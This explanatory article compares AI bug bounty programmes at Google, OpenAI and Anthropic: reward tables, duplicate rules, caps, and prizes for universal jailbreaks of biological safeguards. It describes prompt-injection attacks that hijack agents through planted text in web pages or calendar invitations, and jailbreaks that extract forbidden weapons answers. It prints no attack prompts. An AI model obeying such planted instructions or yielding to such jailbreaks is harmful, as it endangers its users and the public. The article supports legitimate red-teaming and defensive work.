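# How AI bug bounties pay for distinct vulnerabilities

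## What a reward schedule is and what its limits mean

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outside researchers who find security flaws in an organisation's systems and report them privately, so that the organisation can fix them before attackers use them. Google has run one for its web services since November 2010. AI companies now make similar offers for their chatbots, coding tools and models. Each company publishes a reward schedule, which sets out which reports earn money and how much.

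Many organisations accept vulnerability reports without paying for them. A vulnerability disclosure programme provides a channel and rules for reporting flaws, and payment is optional. According to HackerOne, which hosts disclosure and bounty programmes for clients, a disclosure programme has five parts: a statement of purpose, a scope (the systems and kinds of flaw that researchers may look for), a promise not to penalise or sue people who report flaws, instructions for submitting reports, and an explanation of how staff will evaluate them. A bounty programme adds a price list and target response times.

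The US government separates receiving vulnerability reports from paying for them. NIST, its standards institute, recommends a framework for receiving and handling reports across federal systems. CISA, its cybersecurity agency, runs a reporting platform for civilian agencies and offers paid bounties as an optional feature (CISA, 2024). An agency that wants a bounty sets the scope and duration and funds the rewards itself (CISA, 2025). HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* says that unpaid programmes draw less attention from researchers, but that organisations can open more of their systems to them. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it has an interest in the claim that unpaid ones draw less attention.

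AI products have ordinary software flaws, such as a web page that exposes another customer's account, and flaws that come from the model itself. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers its developer tried to block with training or filters. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), for example, required a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a fresh chat. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants, perhaps in a web page or an email, and that a model follows as if its user had written it. Users usually write jailbreaks themselves, but they are usually the victims of prompt injections.

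### From submission to payment

Suppose a researcher with two test accounts on an office product finds that the AI assistant in one account will show her files from the other. According to HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, her report should contain a specific title, numbered steps to reproduce the flaw, a proof of concept (a working demonstration), and an explanation of what an attacker could do with the flaw. Google pays one and a half times the standard amount for an exceptional report, which includes a proposed fix and an analysis of the cause, and half for a poor one.

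An analyst at the company or the hosting platform then triages the report, deciding whether it deserves more work. At the online-shop company Shopify, the analyst may close a report that falls outside the scope, and otherwise takes it to the team that owns the affected system, according to Shopify's *A Look Inside Our Bug Bounty Process*. At Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, a "security shepherd" does this job with some automated help. The shepherd checks that the report has enough information, follows the steps to reproduce the flaw, searches for earlier reports of it and rates its severity, according to Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue*. On HackerOne, a flaw qualifies for a bounty only if staff can reproduce it and did not already know about it.

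The severity rating then mostly determines the amount. Bugcrowd is another hosting platform, and its *Earning Cash Rewards* describes a scale from P1, for critical flaws, to P5, for weaknesses that nobody can exploit. In the rules it posted on Bugcrowd, OpenAI started from the platform's rating, kept the right to change it for likelihood or impact, and paid nothing for P5. Google leaves the decision to a panel of senior security staff who meet every week. Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy* explains that the panel starts from the most dangerous attack it can think of, even if the researcher missed it. The panel lowers the rating if the attack depends on other flaws that nobody has found yet or on very unlikely behaviour by the victim. Google pays a reward only after a quorum of the panel has voted and agreed.

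The whole process takes weeks. HackerOne gives two to four business days for triage, another four to ten days for the company's own review, and about two weeks from submission to payment. It marks these timings as provisional, however, and says elsewhere in the same guide that payment typically follows the repair. Google allows a few days for triage, up to two weeks for processing and another two to three weeks for the panel, so the researcher with the leaking assistant might wait more than a month to learn how much her report earned.

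### Duplicates and root causes

If somebody else had reported the same leak a day earlier, she would probably earn nothing. Bounties usually follow a first-reporter rule, under which the company pays only for the first valid report of a flaw. Google describes its rule as "First in, best dressed". A duplicate is a report of a flaw that someone has already reported or that the company already knows about, and one of the company's own engineers may well have found it first. Google (2023) excluded issues it already knew of from the AI flaws it would pay for.

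When a company closes a researcher's report as a duplicate, it may give her access to the original report or only that report's number, according to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*. If she gets only the number, she cannot check the company's decision.

Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw takes judgement, because one defect can show up in many places. Companies usually look for the root cause, the underlying defect whose repair resolves every report that stems from it. In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, a guide for clients of the platform Intigriti, Anderson suggests that a company in doubt consider whether the repair for the first report would also have resolved the second.

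Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* gives the example of a researcher who files fifty reports of cross-site request forgery (a flaw that lets a hostile website act in a logged-in user's name), one for each page of an application. If no page has protection, engineers can probably add it to all of them with a single change, and the fifty reports earn one reward. If only five of the pages lack protection, Bugcrowd counts five flaws and recommends five rewards. Google also generally pays once per root cause, and in a case like the fifty unprotected pages it would pay for the most serious instance.

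HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* warns researchers that a company can close a report as a duplicate even after it passes triage, because engineers may recognise a shared cause only after studying the code. However, Google sometimes pays for a duplicate that improves the repair or speeds it up, and Bugcrowd gives the later reporter some points on its scoreboard.

The root-cause test suits ordinary code, where engineers can identify the change that fixed the vulnerability. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty because, it said, model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Much of the disagreement over AI bounties stems from this distinction.

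### Five limits that people call a cap

People use the word "cap" for at least five kinds of limit, and a researcher's chance of being paid depends on which ones the company uses.

- A per-report maximum is the most that one report in a category can earn. Google's AI programme pays up to $15,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker extract sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.
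- A category quota limits the number of paid reports within one category of flaw, or the total paid for them. To take an invented case, a company might pay for the first ten data leaks each year and nothing for the eleventh.
- A one-time prize goes to the first person or team that meets a stated condition, as when OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten of its questions.
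- A prize pool is a fixed total that the winners of a competition share. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 had 20 prizes of $500 in credits, or $10,000 in all, by the account of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.
- A submission limit restricts how many reports one researcher may file. On the public programme of the code-hosting company GitHub (2026), a newcomer without a track record may file up to four.

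The $15,000 in Google's table is the most it will pay for a single report of a data leak. If three researchers find three different leaks, each can earn up to $15,000, and Google can owe $45,000 in that category. If $15,000 were a quota for the whole category, the first researcher could take all the money and the other two would get nothing for flaws that were just as new and serious. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* listed the figure among the programme's "category caps", which could be misread as a quota of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* was more exact when it gave the programme's ceiling as $30,000 "for a single issue". In Google's rules for its websites, too, every example gives the reward for one report, and no category has a total.

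A first-reporter rule prevents a second payment for the same flaw, but it isn't a quota, so the next different flaw in the category can still earn the full amount.

Advertised maximums can include bonuses on top of a base amount. Google's $30,000 maximum is a $20,000 base increased by the multiplier for an exceptional report. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, for exceptional critical findings only. The base maximum was still $100,000 in late 2026, when Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported the new total of $172,000. OpenAI was also setting aside separate bonus pools for short campaigns on newly launched features, so a company can use a price list and a pool at the same time.

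Competitions often drop both the first-reporter rule and the open-ended budget. Rao explains in *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?*, a help page of the security platform Cantina, that bounties there pay only the first valid report of an issue, while competitions score every finding the same way regardless of when it was submitted. Under HackenProof's *Judging / Triaging*, a contest researcher can also still receive a bounty for a duplicate report.

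The published wording sometimes leaves the type of limit unclear. OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in its continuing biology programme to $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak", but did not specify in its announcement whether the second researcher to find one would earn the same. The earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) explicitly offered its $25,000 reward to the first.

### Who sets the schedule, and under what pressures

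The organisation that owns the system normally sets the reward schedule and makes the final decision on each payment. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd host the programme and often triage reports for it. In a 2023 report, Rethink Priorities thought the most promising design for AI was instead one in which a third party defines dangerous capabilities and pays people who show that a model has them.

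A reward schedule has to fit a budget, but a company that pays for each flaw cannot know its total bill in advance, because a maximum per report doesn't limit how many flaws researchers find. A prize pool fixes the total before anyone starts. The sums so far look modest for companies of this size. Google had paid a little over $430,000 for flaws in AI products by the time it opened its dedicated AI programme. Rethink Priorities estimated that trying out an AI safety bounty would cost $50,000 to $500,000, plus one to six months of a project manager's time.

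Staff time may be the tighter constraint, since an analyst has to read a worthless report before rejecting it. Google's *Expanding Transparency* counted 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and found that the average report had tripled in length, as researchers used AI agents both to find flaws and to write them up. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products for the rest of the year. It blamed a surge of mostly invalid automated submissions, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (2026) noted that HackerOne's report volume rose 22% in a single quarter. In October the platform gave its clients more control over how many reports they receive. A generous schedule can therefore bring in more reports than a programme's staff can handle, even when few of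 them earn a reward.

Rewards also have to rise steeply enough with severity to make a hard search worthwhile for researchers. GitHub's public programme pays forty times as much for a critical flaw as for a low-severity one, and an earlier GitHub post told researchers that one well-researched finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. Google adjusts its rewards as some targets become harder to attack, and it pays only for security impact, regardless of the risk of bad publicity.

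Instead of reporting a flaw for a reward, a researcher could publish it and take the credit, save it for a competition, or sell it through a broker. Google usually refuses to reward anyone who publishes before it has had reasonable time to fix the flaw, or who reports through a broker. OpenAI binds participants in its biology programme to secrecy by contract. Rethink Priorities saw a drawback in such terms, because a private bounty may pay people who would have probed the model anyway to keep quiet about striking examples of danger. Google, however, will automatically publish reports submitted from December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and let researchers stay anonymous. Researchers who submit those reports will be able to have both the money and a public record of their work.

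A company that manages all of these pressures still has to decide what it wants to pay for. Programmes differ over whether to favour many different flaws, the worst flaw, or every proof that a severe flaw is still there. Suppose that in one month a company receives reports of four unrelated data leaks of middling severity, then a universal jailbreak, and then another universal jailbreak that works after its engineers thought they had fixed the problem. If it wants to learn of as many different flaws as possible, it has a strong reason to pay for the four leaks. If it mainly fears the worst case, it will put most of its budget into the first universal jailbreak. If it wants to know whether the fix held, it also has a reason to pay for the second jailbreak, which a one-time prize would not cover.

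## Paying once for each discrete flaw, by category

A company that wants reports of as many different flaws as possible usually publishes a table of the maximum it will pay per report for each kind of flaw. The first person to report a particular flaw gets the money. Google and OpenAI both run their main AI bounties this way, and Microsoft has extended its own programme to AI, as Quinn notes in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Google and OpenAI also exclude most jailbreaks from their tables and have explained why in some detail.

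### Paying for repairs

OpenAI describes its bounties as payments for fixes. In the rules for the safety bounty it opened in March 2026, it wrote that "the goal of this program is to reward for bug fixes" and that it could not pay for general product improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. In its older security rules, OpenAI promised credit to the first researcher to report a unique flaw, if the report led to a change in code or configuration.

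The main attraction of this arrangement is that each payment helps the company remove a flaw an attacker could have used. Suppose a company pays $10,000 for a report of a leak through an assistant's calendar feature, and its engineers fix it. A second report of the same leak would not help them, so the company keeps its money for the next flaw. Researchers can also see from the table roughly what a finding could earn before they spend a month looking for it, and the company can set higher prices for the harms it fears most.

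Paying once for each flaw depends on staff being able to reproduce it, recognise repeat reports and fix it. Google and OpenAI both doubt that their staff can do this with jailbreaks.

### Why jailbreaks are missing from the table

Google began paying for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. About a year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who types it, so Google finds it hard to judge the harm to users. Jailbreaks are also hard to deduplicate, which matters in a programme where the "first reporter wins". Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

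The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session fits some jailbreaks much better than others. A user who gets a chatbot to insult him is the only audience, but a workable plan for a biological weapon endangers other people. Google (2023) also refused to pay for harmful answers that were already available online, which makes sense because these jailbreaks add little to what the user could have found anyway. Neither argument covers the rare jailbreak that produces something dangerous and hard to find.

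Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks cause harm and that researchers kept asking it to include them in its bounty program.

I think the worry about an infinite supply of flaws is a good reason to refuse an open-ended offer, but not to refuse every payment.

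If a company promised $5,000 for each new jailbreak and people kept finding them, its costwould keep growing, and the model might be no harder to break. A company can avoid this open-ended cost by deciding in advance how many times it will pay. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak.

Google's staff also had trouble reproducing what researchers reported. The same input can produce different responses, closely related models behave slightly differently, and a flaw may vanish and return as training changes. Even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough. Google explained that when an attempt fails, its staff cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour appears only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, an analyst would need 69 independent tries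 for an even chance of seeing it at least once.

OpenAI's early security rules similarly offered no bounty for model safety issues, which it said are not discrete bugs and often take substantial research to address. Reports of these issues went to a separate form so that OpenAI's researchers could use them to improve the model. The exclusion covered jailbreaks, malicious code that a model writes on request, and cases where a model only appears to reveal a secret or run a program. OpenAI made an exception for prompts and responses that had an additional security impact its staff could verify directly on one of its services. It also said it might reward academic research on model safety in very limited cases.

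### Google's prices for AI flaws

In 2023 Google sorted AI flaws largely by the attacker's technique. Its list included prompt attacks, extraction of training data, covert manipulation of a model, inputs that make a model misclassify something, and model theft. Within each group, whether a report qualified depended on the harm. A hidden prompt injection that changed a victim's account was in scope, while a prompt that produced false or forbidden content in the user's own session was not. Extracted training data counted only if it was sensitive and not public. Theft counted only if the attacker obtained a confidential model's exact architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

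When Google opened its dedicated AI programme in October 2025, it sorted flaws mainly by what happens to the victim. According to SecurityWeek, the programme covers attacks that:

- modify a victim's account or data, which Google calls rogue actions
- leak sensitive information without the user's approval
- help with phishing, by planting lasting content on a Google-branded page that other users see without a warning that a user wrote it
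- extract a model's confidential parameters
- persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment
- extract data in other ways
- use server-side features without authorisation
- cause a persistent denial of service.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum around the start of June 2026, gives details about some of these entries. For example, an attacker might manipulate a victim's AI environment with a calendar invitation that makes the victim's assistant do things the victim never intended. The essay also describes a separate, lower category for attacks that bypass access controls but reach only non-sensitive information. A final category covers other flaws, which Google rewards at its discretion.

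Google lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but it seems to pay for some consequences of prompt injection. A planted instruction that makes an assistant delete the victim's files can count as a rogue action, while one that makes it write a silly sentence earns nothing. SecurityWeek quoted Google as saying that a bounty was not "the right format" for problems that concern only content. Google asks people to report those through the feedback functions in its products and to include the model, the context and other technical details.

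The payment also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier covers AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. Its standard tier covers AI features in AI Studio (a tool for developers), Jules (a coding agent) and the less central Workspace applications. Most other AI integrations fall into a third tier.

Google pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a flagship product and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product. A leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either, and rewards in the third tier go up to $10,000. Google used to keep separate reward tables for abuse and security flaws. One panel now considers every report under both categories and pays the higher reward.

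Google also offers a bonus for novelty, but the multiplier for an exceptional report alone can raise the reward for a rogue action in a flagship product from $20,000 to the advertised $30,000. A poor report could halve the reward to $10,000, so the quality of the write-up can change the payment by a factor of three. For the researcher whose office assistant showed her files from another account, the maximum base reward in a core Workspace application would be $15,000. An exceptional report could raise that to $22,500, and a poor one could reduce it to $7,500.

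These prices appear to have held into 2026, since the June essay gave the same $20,000 maximum before multipliers.

Some evidence suggests that the approach works for the flaws Google chose to include. In the first year, Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to make a change. If Google paid only for those, the average reward was a little over $2,000. Google said the rate of changes was similar across its wider bounty programme, which suggests that reports about AI products were about as useful to engineers as reports about ordinary software. However, Google had excluded from the scope the reports it expected to be hardest to act on, so the rate is weak evidence of how jailbreak reports would have fared.

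### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). Ordinary rewards went up to $6,500. Within days it had paid for 14 flaws at an average of $1,287.50, according to Fortune (2023). Most of those rewards were between $200 and $300, and a single payment of $6,500 made up more than a third of the total.

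In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bounty for exceptional findings to $100,000 and ran a promotion on access control flaws, such as those that let a user open somebody else's records by changing an identifier. From 26 March to 30 April, it paid $400 to $13,000 for these flaws, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Both the minimum and maximum were double the usual amounts. The promotion directed researchers towards these flaws while keeping the other categories open.

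OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by the time of that announcement. A year later the count was 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. So OpenAI paid for about as many flaws in the year after the increase as in the two years before it. The higher maximum may have helped, but OpenAI was also adding products, which gave researchers more to search.

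Raising the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 did little for the typical reward. A few days after the count of 409, Quinn found 417 rewarded flaws on the programme's page and an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months. This average was less than half that of the programme's first days and about 0.6% of the new maximum. Few researchers find an exceptional critical flaw, so the increase would have made no difference to most of them.

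OpenAI changed its bounty ranges on 2 November 2026. The midpoints for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the developer platform, can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000.

OpenAI then multiplies the base by up to three bonuses, for the quality of the report, the researcher's loyalty to the programme and the priority of the target. In the example that produces the highest advertised payment, the flaw is in a recently launched feature, which brings a factor of 1.30, and the report is of high quality, which brings 1.15, according to Punto Informatico. The researcher also belongs to a loyalty tier called "31337 (eleet)", an old hacker spelling of "elite". Dividing the published total by the base and the other two factors leaves 1.15 for loyalty:

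$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The bonuses compound. If OpenAI simply added 30%, 15% and 15%, the total would be $160,000.

A second example supports the same three factors. According to Clubic, OpenAI used to pay $6,500 for a flaw that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, and would now pay $51,577. Multiplying the new $30,000 base by those factors gives $51,577.50. Both totals are illustrations that OpenAI published, not payments it had made.

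| | Ordinary critical flaw | Exceptional critical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum base, April 2023 | $6,500 | $20,000 |
| Maximum base, March 2025 | $6,500 | $100,000 |
| Maximum base, November 2026 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| With the three bonuses, November 2026 | $51,577 | $171,925 |

The 30% bonus for recent features draws researchers to code that few outsiders have examined. The 15% bonus for quality goes to researchers whose demonstrations work reliably, which helps engineers isolate the flaw and test a fix. This is a much weaker incentive than Google's, which pays three times as much for an exceptional report as for a poor one.

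The loyalty bonus depends on the researcher's history with the programme, which has five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. A newcomer without it who reported the same exceptional flaw equally well would receive $149,500, or $22,425 less. The bonus departs a little from setting a price for each flaw, though it may make sense for a company that wants skilled people to keep coming back.

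OpenAI also applied the new prices to reports still awaiting a decision. For rewards paid in the 30 days before the announcement, it promised researchers the difference if the new ranges would have given them more. Without a rule like this, a researcher who reported a serious flaw in October would have been paid less than one who waited until November, and researchers might have learned to delay reports whenever they expected prices to rise.

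Punto Informatico considered OpenAI's earlier rewards rather low compared with those of its competitors, citing the $5,000 that Parameter Labs researchers received for a flaw that exposed private chats. The same article illustrated the $100,000 maximum with a flaw that lets an attacker read users' messages. The two flaws may have differed in severity, but the gap shows how much a reward depends on the company's rating of the report, whatever the maximum.

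Automated reports may also explain why OpenAI now rewards a working demonstration. The open-source project curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some of them generated with AI. Clubic compares the two cases but notes that OpenAI did not explicitly present its new terms as a response to such reports.

### OpenAI's safety bounty

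By the time of that revision, OpenAI had also begun paying for some safety problems that it once considered unsuitable for a bounty. On 25 March, it announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense (OpenAI, 2026). It divided these problems into three groups.

The largest group concerns agents, which are AI products that carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing or sending messages. OpenAI pays when text an attacker has planted reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. It also pays when an agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, or takes another action that could plausibly cause material harm. The group includes flaws involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to email, databases and other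 outside applications.

A second group covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including responses that reveal information about how its models reason. The third covers the signals OpenAI uses to judge whether an account is genuine, so a researcher could report a way to bypass its automation controls or escape a suspension. A flaw that gives users access to features or data beyond their permissions belongs in the security bounty. Staff from both programmes review the reports and can move them between the two.

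OpenAI pays researchers up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The company has discretion over the amount. The maximum was 7.5% of what its security bounty then offered for an exceptional finding.

OpenAI will consider flaws outside the three groups if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It had earlier used the word "discrete" when explaining why safety issues did not belong in a bounty. It seems to have kept the requirement for discrete fixes and found safety problems that meet it. For example, if an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, engineers may be able to change which actions need the user's approval. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, and OpenAI deals with some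 of them in private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk.

For hijacked agents and the leaks they cause, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time, which makes a report much easier to check. If an attack works half the time and attempts are independent, an analyst who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

An attack can be useful to an attacker even if its success rate is far below OpenAI's threshold. If a planted instruction works on only 5% of the agents that read it, an attacker who gets it in front of 100 agents can expect about five successes and has a better than 99% chance of at least one. The threshold therefore excludes some attacks that could work well in practice, but it lets OpenAI's staff confirm reports in a few minutes.

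### Six rewards by June 2026

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this threshold and to much else about the safety bounty. It argued that a flaw could do substantial damage even if a researcher could reproduce it in only one scenario. It treated the 50% condition as applying to every report, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to hijacked agents and the resulting leaks. The essay also quoted a more flexible passage from the programme's rules, under which OpenAI accepts attacks that work only some of the time if their impact is high and the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke.

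The essay's most striking evidence was how little OpenAI had paid. The programme had rewarded six flaws, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the essay, OpenAI's systems might already be mostly robust, too few people might know about the programme, or OpenAI might be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The essay considered the first explanation the most likely.

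The essay dated the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it publicly. A few days after the announcement, Quinn found two rewards averaging $500 and took them to be new. But if OpenAI had paid them after the announcement, they would have fallen within the essay's three months and raised the average above the $250 minimum. It therefore seems more likely that OpenAI paid them before the announcement. In that case, it had paid two rewards averaging $500 and then four of $250, or about $2,000 in all.

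The essay omits another explanation. OpenAI can move a report from the safety bounty to the security bounty, which pays more, so some of the most serious reports may have been counted in the security bounty's total.

The number of rejected reports would help separate these possibilities. If hundreds of capable researchers had tried and found almost nothing, OpenAI's systems would look robust. If only twenty people had submitted reports, a lack of publicity would be the better explanation. If OpenAI had rejected many convincing reports, that would suggest it read its rules narrowly. The essay criticized OpenAI for not disclosing what it had accepted or rejected, or why. Google's first-year figures were more useful here because they let outsiders compare the number of reports with the number that led to changes.

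The essay recommended that AI companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, advertise their bounties inside their products, and pay more for the most dangerous findings. It also recommended paying for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, including some jailbreaks, and setting a much lower threshold for reproducibility, because a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt to get help with a weapon and even a single instance has research value.

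The essay and OpenAI disagree about what to reward, as well as how much to pay. OpenAI pays for reports that tell its engineers what to repair. The essay would also have it pay for evidence that a danger exists, even if nobody yet knows how to remove it. A company could reasonably want both, but a table of fixable flaws is poorly suited to the second, because the conditions that keep the table manageable also exclude much of that evidence. The essay acknowledges that safety bounties might make a negligible difference, and asks companies to study whether they help.

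### No quotas by category

None of the Google and OpenAI programme terms described above includes a category quota. OpenAI's $7,500 maximum for a safety problem and Google's $15,000 maximum for a data leak apply to each report separately. OpenAI's bonus pools for short campaigns come closest to a quota. A pool limits the extra money a campaign can pay out, but it does not by itself limit how many flaws in the new feature can earn a base bounty.

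Google and OpenAI control their spending mostly by judging each report individually. Their staff decide whether a flaw is in scope, whether it is new, how severe it is and, in OpenAI's safety programme, whether it deserves any reward. This gives the companies more flexibility than a quota would, and it avoids turning away a serious flaw because ten others came first. The drawback for researchers is that if a company quietly becomes stricter about severity or duplicates, they may find out only when their own reports earn less than they expected. With a published quota, they would at least know when the money had run out.

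## Prizes for universal jailbreaks: the first one only, or each new one

Researchers competing for a one-time prize know that the offer ends once someone wins it. OpenAI has offered such prizes for universal jailbreaks of its models' biological safeguards. Anthropic offers to pay for each new universal jailbreak. Both companies select the participants and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

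### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened its first biology round on 17 July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for its user. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). Applicants described their experience and submitted a 150-word plan, and testing began on 29 July.

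The $10,000 prize was for a weaker but still worrying result. A team that needs a different prompt for each question has to find ten working prompts instead of one, but it still gets all ten answers.

On 25 August, less than a month after that testing began, OpenAI started taking applications for a round on GPT-5 with the same two prizes. This time, a winning prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation.

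In April 2026, OpenAI opened a round on GPT-5.5 running in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. It cut the number of questions from ten to five. Five are probably easier to clear with one prompt, so the main prize may have become easier to win. But OpenAI also dropped the prize for teams that needed several prompts.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 round into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward.

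| Model | Opened | Questions | One universal prompt | Several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000, first only | $10,000, first team only |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | $25,000, first only | $10,000, first team only |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, first only | No set prize |
| GPT-5.6 (and GPT-5.5 until 27 July) | July 2026 | Not announced | $50,000, "first" not specified | No set prize |

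The July terms no longer include the word "first". In *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*, NDTV took this to mean that the highest payment would go to "researchers who discover" a universal jailbreak, but OpenAI did not promise to pay every finder.

The change may be deliberate. A one-time prize suits a test that lasts a few weeks, but in a permanent programme it would leave researchers with no prize to win after the first success, at least until OpenAI added another model. OpenAI might also pay once for each model, which would keep its costs predictable and still give researchers a reason to keep looking. An applicant would be wise to ask which rule applies before spending a month on the search.

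The doubled reward also applied to GPT-5.5 for the last few weeks of its testing. Doubling it would have had no effect if somebody had already won the only prize for that model, so either nobody had won it by 9 July, or OpenAI had stopped limiting the reward to the first finder.

OpenAI did not say whether it would pay for only the first universal jailbreak or for each new one. When it announced later rounds, it did not report the results of earlier ones, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcements whether anyone has won, how long participants searched or how much OpenAI paid them.

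### What the second finder can expect

A researcher who clears all ten of the GPT-5 questions with one prompt has no claim to the $25,000 prize if somebody else did the same first. She doesn't fit the description of the $10,000 prize either, because she used only one prompt.

That leaves the smaller awards that OpenAI may grant at its discretion for "partial wins". The phrase most naturally describes clearing only some of the questions, and it is unclear whether a complete but late jailbreak would count. On the application page for that round, OpenAI listed the programme's value as $0 to $25,000. She might receive several thousand dollars if OpenAI found her method useful, or nothing. OpenAI's terms included no criteria or examples to help her guess.

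A researcher who clears nine of the ten questions could be in a better position than the second researcher to clear all ten, because nine out of ten is plainly a partial win. The July 2026 terms have the same wording about partial wins, so if OpenAI still pays only the first finder, the second finder's position has not improved.

### The case for a single prize

The best argument for paying only for the first universal jailbreak is that it shows whether a capable outsider can break the safeguard, which is what the company most needs to know before relying on it. The company will then probably change the safeguard, so it may learn less from further jailbreaks of the old version.

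A single prize is also easy to judge. Staff only have to check whether a prompt clears every question and which team submitted it first. If each new jailbreak earned $25,000, they would also have to decide whether the tenth was new or a reworded version of the third, which would cause constant arguments. A single prize also keeps the budget nearly fixed. OpenAI committed to at most $35,000 in set prizes in each of its 2025 rounds.

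The disadvantage is that the advertised amount overstates what a researcher can expect to earn. Suppose ten equally skilled researchers each have an independent 20% chance of finding a different universal jailbreak. If the company pays $25,000 for each one, every researcher can expect $5,000 on average, and the company can expect to pay $50,000 in total. If it pays only the first finder, the chance that anybody wins is

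1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The company then expects to pay about $22,300, or $2,230 per researcher. It would have to raise the single prize to about $56,000 to give them the same expected reward as before. The gap grows as more researchers join, so a company offering a one-time prize has some reason to keep the group small or the prize large. OpenAI's $50,000 prize may look generous or modest depending on how many people it admits. OpenAI has not announced that number.

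### Anthropic's payments for each new jailbreak

Anthropic began offering money for universal jailbreaks almost a year before OpenAI did. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI developers and listed only Anthropic as having such a bounty.

In August 2024, Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, said there was "a broad recognition" that people could jailbreak every deployed model to some extent, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic responded by offering to pay only for jailbreaks that worked across many harmful questions. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for each "novel, universal" jailbreak in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduces the number of flaws the company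 might have to pay for, though nobody knows by how much.

Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 the following May, for verified universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released. That round closed after a short application period, and the participants moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, if the jailbreaks produced information about biological threats.

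The maximum has since risen to $35,000 "per novel, universal jailbreak identified", according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), whose terms are dated 16 March. The programme is permanent and accepts reports at any time. Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced current model and its filters.

The $35,000 is a maximum, and most successful researchers may receive less. Anthropic scores each report on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and pays on a sliding scale. It keeps the scoring guide private and has sole discretion over the final decision. It also does not define "novel", so a researcher who modifies an earlier jailbreak cannot know in advance whether the new version will qualify.

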